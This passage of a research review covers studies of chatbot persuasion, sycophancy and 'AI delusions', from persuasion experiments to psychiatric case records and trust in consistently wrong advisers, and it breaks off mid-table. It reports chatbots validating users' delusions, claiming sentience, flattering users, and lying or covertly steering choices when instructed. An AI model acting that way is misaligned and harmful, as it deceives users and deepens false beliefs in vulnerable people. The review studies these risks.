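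Some of the low scores also reflect slant more than falsehood. The fact-checker gave 0 out of 100 to two passages printed by Lin and colleagues, one praising Harris's ethics and the other praising Trump's integrity, partly because they were one-sided. Another low-scoring passage was out of date. It said that Harris supported Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan that she had backed earlier and then dropped. Partisan bias in the fact-checker is a less likely explanation for the gap. The researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to about 800 Democrats and Republicans, and on average the group agreed with every one.

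Neither the *Science* study nor the *Nature* study, then, shows that falsehood itself is more persuasive than truth. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarizes the research as showing that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. That fits the data, but most of the models weren't told to lie, and neither study matched a true case against a false one as the conspiracy experiments did. Both studies also measured opinions about policies and candidates, not belief in factual claims. Still, people seem to give invented facts about as much credit as real ones, so a chatbot that runs out of real facts can continue persuading them with invented ones.

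### How long the effect lasts

If a rush of claims only overwhelms people for a moment, its effect should disappear quickly. A chatbot's long, instant replies leave people little time for scrutiny, and psychologists have found that opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner.

A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* study still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained when they contacted their American participants again more than a month later. They calculated how much of each person's initial change of mind was still there at the follow-up. This is not a randomised comparison, because people can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the side the chatbot took. When the researchers instead compared people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the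 pro-Trump one, the remaining gap in preference was 26% of the original, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, at least as large a share as for human persuaders. This is evidence against the idea that AI persuasion is unusually shallow, but the comparison is rough because so little of either effect remained.

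These figures describe a single conversation with no follow-up. Someone who returns to the same chatbot every week may hear the claim again before the first effect fades, but none of the three studies tested repeated exposure.

### What confidence adds

Sadi and colleagues found that most wrong chatbot answers contain no hedge. To learn whether the lack of hedging makes these answers more convincing, researchers have to compare versions of the same answer that differ only in how sure they sound.

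Kim and colleagues tested hedged answers in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an early experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

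Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared how often models were right with how often people thought they were. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

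If a longer explanation raises confidence without making the answer more accurate, some of the apparent effect of evidence may come from the answer merely seeming well supported. But length doesn't fully explain persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion than the number of words.

Evidence conflicts on whether emphatic language, as distinct from a lack of hedging, makes claims more persuasive. In a version of the quiz experiment published under Philipp Schoenegger's name, a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders was partly explained by its use of maximisers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer maximisers and other intensifying words than the human persuaders did, but were still more persuasive. They also hedged less than people, but adjusting for all of these word choices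 did not reduce their advantage. Neither study randomly varied the wording, so both show only correlations between word choice and persuasion.

It therefore seems that a chatbot can convince people with a plain statement, without sounding emphatic, and that hedging makes it somewhat less convincing. Whether more hedging would protect people depends on which answers the chatbot hedges. If it hedged every answer, people would also trust the correct ones less, and models usually state their wrong answers without hedging. The experiments on expressed uncertainty show what hedging could do if it were well placed, which is more than it does when models choose their own wording.

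### What conversation adds

The same false claim could be more convincing from a chatbot than on a web page, because the chatbot can answer each doubt as the person raises it.

The *Science* study compared conversations with a 200-word persuasive message that participants only read. GPT-4o's message shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model shifted them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no such advantage in its American experiments, where interactive messages designed to make people think harder were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study was much larger, so it was better able to detect a difference of a few points.

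Even so, its comparison doesn't show that the exchange itself persuades people. A nine-minute conversation has room for many more claims than a 200-word text. Ten additional claims, at 0.3 points each, would be enough to produce the whole GPT-4o difference. A fairer test would give readers a static text with as many claims as the conversation contained.

A conversation lets a chatbot tailor its argument to the person, but this seems to matter little. In the *Science* study, giving the models information about participants, such as their age, their politics and the reasons for their initial view, increased persuasion by about 0.4 points. In Poland, chatbots that personalised their arguments did slightly better than those that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

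Conversation may affect memory more than opinion. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию*, a Russian-language news report, describes an experiment in which 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short distraction, some read an AI summary of the article, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. The AI gave only accurate information in half of the summary and chatbot groups and mixed in false details in the other half. Everyone then answered 15 questions about the original article, five of them about things that weren't in it.

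The people who talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. Those who read the misleading summary reported slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing the same kind of falsehood in a conversation and on a page, and the conversation misled people more. But each group had only 36 people, and a chatbot may repeat a false detail over several turns, whereas a summary states it once.

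People who talked to the misleading chatbot also had the lowest confidence in their memories of any group, and they were less confident in their correct answers than people who had received accurate information. The false details seem to have made people's existing memories less clear as well as adding to them. People who are less sure of their memories may be less able to notice the next false claim, although the experiment did not test that.

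A personable style can also make a chatbot seem conversational within a single reply. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University article, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested the effect of this style with false health advice. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, received false information in either a more or a less conversational style, and rated the chatbot's credibility. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

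People found information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when the information was absurd. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty style weakens the common assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the question. This is consistent with the small effects of personalisation, because an answer can feel personal without using any information about the person. McVerry reports the direction of the effect but not its size, and a credibility rating after one reply is a less direct measure of persuasion than a change in belief.

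The same experiment tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer. Some of them could ignore the button, while others had to click it before going on. The rest had no way to check. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click it did so.

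That result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Where clicking on the fact-check was optional, the people who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with, so their lower trust could be a cause of checking as well as a result of it. The half who didn't click continued to trust the chatbot after it gave them false medical advice.

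## Who is most easily persuaded?

The chatbot changed some people's beliefs much more than others' in the conspiracy experiments, so Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments to see whose beliefs changed most. Of the personal traits they measured, attitudes to AI best predicted the change. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the chatbot argued, and people who used AI often changed theirs less. Politics, religiosity and age were not reliably linked to how much people's beliefs changed.

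The users harmed most are a much smaller group, whose false beliefs grew during long conversations with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them. Chatbots probably worsen such beliefs in people who are already vulnerable, but there is less evidence that chatbots cause them in healthy people.

### Trust, habit and education

The pooled analysis used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups of similar people who respond more or less strongly to a treatment. It compared people who heard the case for their theory with similar people who heard the case against it. The swing is the difference between their changes in belief. For example, if a chatbot raises a group's belief by 12 points when it argues for a theory and lowers it by 13 when it argues against, the swing is 25 points.

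The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI. The swing adds the effects in both directions, so this is 2.7 points each way if they contribute equally. Frequent use was associated with a swing 4.2 points smaller, and more education with one 1.6 points smaller. Women's beliefs shifted somewhat more than men's, but mainly when the chatbot argued against a theory.

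People who trusted AI more were easier to talk out of a theory as well as into one, so trust in AI is not quite the same as gullibility. It is less clear why frequent users changed their views less, especially since they probably also trust AI more than most people do. They may have caught chatbots making mistakes, or long and fluent answers may impress them less. The study tested neither explanation.

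The researchers randomly assigned which side the chatbot argued, so the study is good evidence that people who trust AI more change their beliefs more. It doesn't show that trust is the cause. People who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade, such as knowing less about the theory they named, and lowering their trust might leave them just as persuadable. The analysis was also exploratory and covered around ten traits. A trait that made no difference would produce a result as strong as the one for education about 4% of the time, so with that many traits the education result could be due to chance.

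The lack of a link with politics does not show that left and right are equally easy to persuade of, say, a false claim about an election. If one political group were easier to talk into a theory but harder to talk out of it by the same amount, its swing would look ordinary. The experiments also left out committed believers and sceptics, among whom political differences might be greatest.

The forest estimated a swing of 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. Some of that range probably comes from the chatbots, because the forest's inputs also included each person's experiment and the model they talked to. Claude, Gemini and Grok produced swings of about 40 points, while GPT-4o produced one of about 16 when it had to stick to accurate claims. The theory also mattered, with a swing of 38.7 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job and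 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive American military site. The effect of trust is modest compared with these differences.

### From one false claim to a system of beliefs

Coming to believe one false claim is different from developing a delusion. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The beliefs that chatbots created in the conspiracy experiments mostly do not fit this definition. One participant's belief in chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 during a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after a second chatbot rebutted the invented evidence.

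*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the worst cases outside the laboratory. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to escape. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

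Beliefs like these tend to be connected and to support one another. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of conversations in which users took technical glitches, coincidences and social media activity as proof of a plot against them. The users came to believe that relatives, colleagues and intelligence services were involved, and Claude confirmed the plot with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". Once a person treats every event as evidence, correcting one false claim changes little, because the person still holds the other beliefs and can use them to explain the correction away.

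Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI delusions" instead, because psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised thought.

### How agreement can turn a doubt into a conviction

A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Its conclusion therefore comes from the user, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments had a conclusion to argue for. Developers can make a chatbot sycophantic by accident, because they train models partly on users' ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly.

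Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this could lead to a delusion. A user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which is true in the model, or dangerous. She starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views. The more strongly she believes a view, the likelier she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
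3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the view she has just voiced, even if that means inventing it.
4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance that vaccines are dangerous tells a sycophantic chatbot that she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot has two facts to draw on: a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child had a severe allergic reaction to a shot. It either tells her about the allergic reaction or falsely says that the study did find a link. Either reply multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), which raises her belief from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to voice the same doubt in the next round and have the chatbot support it again.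 Once she has heard 12 more replies for the false view than against it, she is over 99% sure.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It was significantly more common when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, caused it less often. As a rough guide to real chatbots, the researchers cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of responses from several leading models.

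A chatbot that never states a falsehood can produce the same spiral, though less often. In another version of the simulation, the chatbot could choose which fact to report but could not invent one. With two facts to choose from, at least one points towards the falsehood 64% of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot can usually find true support for a user who voices that falsehood. If every reply is sycophantic, these numbers imply a tipping point at about 71% confidence in the falsehood, above which a user will mostly hear true facts that support it. This has the same effect as paltering, which is deliberately misleading someone with true statements, although here nobody intends to mislead the user.

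The simulated user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. When the researchers let her suspect sycophancy, she spiralled into false belief much less often, though it still happened sometimes. She also has no doctor, friend or newspaper to consult. The model therefore shows that agreement alone can make a careful reasoner certain of something false, but not how often this happens to real people.

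### What real conversations look like

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported, or whose families had reported, psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. An LLM labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' 78% of the time in a sample. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. It also labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

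The chatbots often rephrased what someone had said, took it a little further and then called it unique or important. One user mentioned that an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". About half of the logs contained a pseudoscientific theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. Conversations tended to continue longer after such a claim.

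These logs match the pattern in the formal model, but they can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion, so they couldn't compare them with logs from similar people who came to no harm, whose chatbots may have been just as sycophantic.

Sharma and colleagues instead studied ordinary use, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. After a first screening, another Claude model rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's view of reality. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as "severe", meaning Claude had confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example because they acted on it. The second figure also includes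 conversations rated "moderate", so it is not a share of the first.

Outright fabrication was rare even in conversations rated moderate or severe. Claude most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, and next most often by giving precise answers about things it couldn't know. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If developers train models on such ratings, they may reward responses that distort users' view of reality.

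Problems were more common when the user was in distress, depended on Claude, felt emotionally attached to it or treated it as an authority. Attachment and deference were most strongly linked to signs that a risky conversation had distorted the user's beliefs or actions. This resembles the link between trust and persuasion in the conspiracy experiments. However, a Claude model judged both the user's attitude and the outcome from the same transcript, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

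Frequent chatbot users were harder to persuade in the experiments, yet people in delusional spirals use chatbots heavily. One possible reason is that the experimental chatbots argued a case of their own, and participants sent them at most ten messages. People used to chatbots may find that easier to resist than weeks of praise for their own ideas. Delusions may also lead people to use chatbots more, since someone who thinks a chatbot is sentient has a reason to keep talking to it.

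### How many people show signs of psychosis or mania?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. The signs appear in about 0.01% of messages. As Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, points out, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Together the figures give:

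800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. It did not give a new share, but if the share had stayed the same, the total would be about 630,000.

When a condition is this rare, small measurement errors have large effects. Suppose only 0.02% of the 800 million users, or 160,000 people, really show these signs. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 144,000 people correctly and about 400,000 by mistake. The measured share would be roughly 0.07%, and nearly three quarters of the people flagged would have been flagged by mistake. These error rates are made up, but OpenAI warns of the same problem and says its estimates may change materially.

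The count could also be too low. The detector will miss some people, and OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a separate, less severe signal, so the 0.07% may leave out people with a single fixed false belief. The figure also does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of its hundreds of millions of users will have psychosis or mania for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

At the rate of severe ratings in the Claude study, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 rated severe. These would involve fewer than 76,000 people, because one person in a spiral could have many such conversations.

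Newer models may have lowered these rates. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. It also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. In the last published trend for Claude, however, the share of conversations with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, among conversations with user feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

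### Do chatbots cause delusions or attract people who already have them?

Moore and colleagues mention Olsen and colleagues' earlier review of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. A study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, looked more closely at how such cases develop. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 and classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

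The researchers compared these patients with 28 others who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a third group, who used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
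| Delusions about AI, no record of use | 28 | 29% |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 | 18% |

The high share of first episodes could mean that chatbots bring on psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The patients with chatbot-linked psychosis also had no unusual history of severe illness, since they did not differ from the other patients in hospital stays, psychiatric medication or suicide attempts, according to Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026). Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024.

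But illness could also come first. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that the early stages of psychosis are confusing and that people in them are "hungry for answers". If they take their questions to a chatbot, first episodes will be common among chatbot users whether or not the chatbot does any harm. The timing is weak evidence too. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after GPT-4o's release, compared with about 16 if they had been spread evenly over the study period. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and press coverage had probably made doctors more likely to ask about them.

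The researchers also judged the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. It amplified existing symptoms in 18, was the object of the delusion in six, seemed to set off new symptoms in three, and helped to build the delusion in one. An expert quoted by Kommersant maintains that AI cannot make a healthy person paranoid. The three cases of new symptoms are only weak evidence against that, since early symptoms are easy to overlook and the rating system had no clinical validation. The study also covered a single medical centre and could include only the chatbot use mentioned in its records.

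Attraction is an incomplete explanation because some people start using chatbots for other things and only gradually begin to ask them for personal advice. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls this "relational drift". Torres, who started with office tasks, fits this description. But Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, notes that it is hard to establish what leads people in distress to chatbots, partly because the companies disclose little.

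Part of the dispute is about what counts as a cause. A chatbot that turns a faint suspicion into a settled delusion has done harm, even if the person was already becoming ill. The Vanderbilt cases and the formal model both fit this account better than one in which chatbots make healthy people psychotic. In the model, a user who already leans towards a falsehood is the most likely to spiral. The hospital records can't show how much milder the 18 amplified cases would have been without a chatbot.

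## Do users stop trusting a chatbot that keeps being wrong?

Most persuasion experiments give people one conversation with a chatbot they have never used before. In everyday life, people go back to the same chatbot, so they can learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), tests whether they do. In its experiments, people came to rely less on a chatbot that kept being wrong, but only if they saw the right answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). Without this feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right all four times.

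### Five conversations with one adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were. The questions were the kind where the intuitive answer is wrong. One asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and puts it in the pool (it falls). The students got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

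Students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. Students knew only that the advisor might not always be correct. The first four conversations gave the chatbot a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. After each conversation, which lasted a little over a minute on average, students answered the question again and saw the right answer. The fifth conversation was about a question the student was unsure of, and the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. The chatbot's answer was right about half the time.

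The second experiment repeated this with 128 other students, who never saw the right answers. The table shows how many students switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the chatbot's record made a large difference, but the chatbot still won over 61% of students after four wrong answers. Some would have switched anyway because they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues put that share at about 40%, so the always-wrong chatbot still had some influence, though much less. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since you can pick the other answer. Students who expected the pattern to continue should therefore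 have kept their own answer in the last round, but most students switched. They may have thought four answers were too few to judge by, or found the fifth argument convincing.

A good record also made a later false claim easier to believe. When a chatbot that had always been right argued for a wrong answer in the last round, 96% of students accepted the answer, although only 24 students were in this group.

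Without feedback, the students followed all three chatbots equally, regardless of how accurate each had been. They did have some idea of the difference, since they rated the always-right chatbot as wrong less often than the other two.

### Answers people were sure of

These results could mislead because the experiments took place at different times with different students, and because the last question was one each student was unsure about, which makes persuasion easy. A third experiment, with 420 students, dealt with both problems. Students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

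Half the students had conversations as before. The other half saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant", stating which answer was correct and giving no reasons.

| Record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, without | Hint, with feedback | Hint, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The chatbot's record again mattered only when students got feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot did better than the always-right one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record helps. With feedback, the always-wrong chatbot still talked 21% of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, though the group had only about 50 students and that share was not significantly above chance.

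The researchers suggest that people learn from feedback whether the adviser's answer is a good or bad signal. If a good record instead worked by building rapport over several conversations, it should have mattered much less for a bare hint, but on their main test it mattered about as much. The evidence is mixed, though, because the result depends on the measure. A perfect record rather than a hopeless one multiplied the odds of persuasion by about eight in conversation and five with hints, which is fairly similar. In percentage points, the gap was 46 in conversation and 19 with hints.

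### Chatbots compared with people

The fourth experiment used American adults recruited online instead of students. Of these, 263 received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, each told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone got feedback, and in the first four rounds advisers were right either every time or half the time.

Across all five rounds, people ended up with the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was human, including rounds in which they agreed from the start. In the last round, where the adviser always disagreed with them, GPT-5 persuaded over 90% of people if it had been right in every earlier round and 55% if it had been right in half of them. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which are too close to tell apart.

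A perfect record did so little for human advisers probably partly because they often couldn't explain the right answer. When arguing for a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a partner that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". An adviser who gives a bad reason for a right answer doesn't look knowledgeable. People may also expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so rely more on its past answers when judging its next one. Nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

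### Is trust lost or earned?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a chatbot starts high and is lost rather than gained. GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first round, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%. Four correct answers in a row raised GPT-5's figure only to 90%, which was not a significant change. The researchers had expected people to be wary of an unfamiliar chatbot at first and to trust it more as it answered correctly.

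Part of this matches an older finding about human advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisers' reputations form quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. But their participants gave advice less weight than their own opinion, whereas the people who talked to GPT-5 mostly deferred to it.

The first half of the conclusion, that trust starts high, is well supported, but the second half needs some qualification. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 argued mostly for true answers in the first round but only about half the time in the last, which made any growth in trust harder to detect. When the researchers compared rounds in which the truth was randomly assigned, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%, though a different choice of baseline made the increase less certain. Similarly, among students in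 the third experiment who were sure of their answers, the always-right chatbot persuaded 67% of those who could see that it had been right and 38% of those who couldn't. So a good record does seem to increase trust when there is room for it to grow. People who are unsure to begin with follow the chatbot so readily that there is hardly any room.

### Rejecting a falsehood but not the chatbot

In the first four rounds of the second experiment, students without feedback answered questions they felt sure about. When the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet in the last round, the students who had heard only false claims were as easy to persuade as those who had heard only true ones, even though they had rejected nearly half of the claims that contradicted their own answers. They may have been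 confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found something similar when more than 200 people judged AI answers and explanations, some deliberately misleading. People's trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation given with it, and little of that trust carried over to the next task. People who repeatedly caught errors slowly lost trust, but a run of good explanations restored it.

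The advantage of true claims also depends on how confident the user is. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the chatbot's record could not distort the comparison. They estimated that arguing for the truth was only about one percentage point more effective than arguing for a falsehood when users were 50% sure of their answer, but about 17 points more effective when they were 90% sure.

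Almost all of this came from people who were right at first. The chatbot could talk an estimated 82% of them out of a correct answer if they were 50% sure, and 60% if they were 90% sure. Among people who were wrong, confidence made much less difference, with 83% persuaded at the lower level and 77% at the higher. That is good news for people who know their subject, but feeling sure is a poor guide to knowing it, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were chosen to be tricky, so the share would be lower for everyday facts.

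Some falsehoods were also hard for the chatbot to defend. For example, it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10 had filled half the jar on day 5, rather than day 9. The chatbot conceded in 54% of those conversations. Across all the experiments, chatbots conceded in 8% of conversations in which they argued for a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Excluding the conversations with concessions slightly weakened the overall truth advantage, but the link with confidence remained. There was no truth advantage with one-line hints, which contain no argument to challenge.

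### Flattery and careful thinking

The researchers had an LLM label what happened in each conversation to see which tactics were associated with success. Flattery stood out, as the chatbot's odds of winning over someone it disagreed with were about 1.5 times as high in conversations where it complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning.

The causation could run the other way, since a chatbot might compliment people because they are starting to agree. But flattery in the chatbot's very first message was associated with odds about 2.5 times as high, even after accounting for how the person had opened the conversation. This is still a correlation, and flattery clearly isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5 was very persuasive but flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

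Students who like thinking problems through, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. The chatbot's success rate was about 4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the trait. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. The chatbot's arguments were fluent and dense, so a willingness to work through them may protect students more than some background in the subject.

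### Was it a mistake or a lie?

Even people who realised that the chatbot was unreliable didn't know why. After the first experiment, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that its wrong statements were errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9 for the always-wrong chatbot, and both were 4.9 for the half-right one. Students suspected incompetence and deceit about equally, and suspected both more when the chatbot was wrong more often, although every wrong answer it defended was deliberate.

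Four wrong answers in a row were evidence of deceit. An adviser who guesses on two-option questions will get four in a row wrong one time in 16. If the adviser is normally right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated, this should happen only once in 10,000 sets of four questions. But the students had some reason not to suspect deceit, because these were trick questions, and a chatbot that shared common misconceptions could have got several of them wrong honestly.

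People seem to expect machines to make mistakes. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people interpreted replies that didn't fit the conversation. Those who believed the replies came from an AI attributed them to misunderstanding 455 times, compared with 177 times for those who believed they came from a human. Some users take the blame for a chatbot's mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, people attributed a factual mistake to human error, such as an unclear question, in about 12% of reactions.

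Deceit is even harder to recognise when the chatbot says nothing that can be marked as factually wrong. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help after randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards those books and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% chose one, about twice the share expected by chance. Only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

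Accidental errors and deliberate deception call for different precautions. If a chatbot's errors are accidental, it makes sense to check its answers to hard questions and trust it on easy ones. If someone has instructed it to mislead, a user who believes the errors are accidental will check the wrong answers, because the ones that need checking are those where that person has something to gain, however easy the question is.

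### How people judge human advisers without feedback

Earlier research found that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without seeing the right answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which held more. They then heard advice from virtual advisers with human faces and recorded voices, some right 80% of the time and others 60%. Even participants who got no feedback were influenced more by the accurate advisers.

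They could do this because agreement carries information. Suppose you are right with probability *a* and an adviser, judging independently, is right with probability *b*. On a two-option question you agree when both of you are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreeing = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If you are right more often than not, you will agree more often with an accurate adviser than with an inaccurate one. How much more often depends on how often you are right.

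| Your own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
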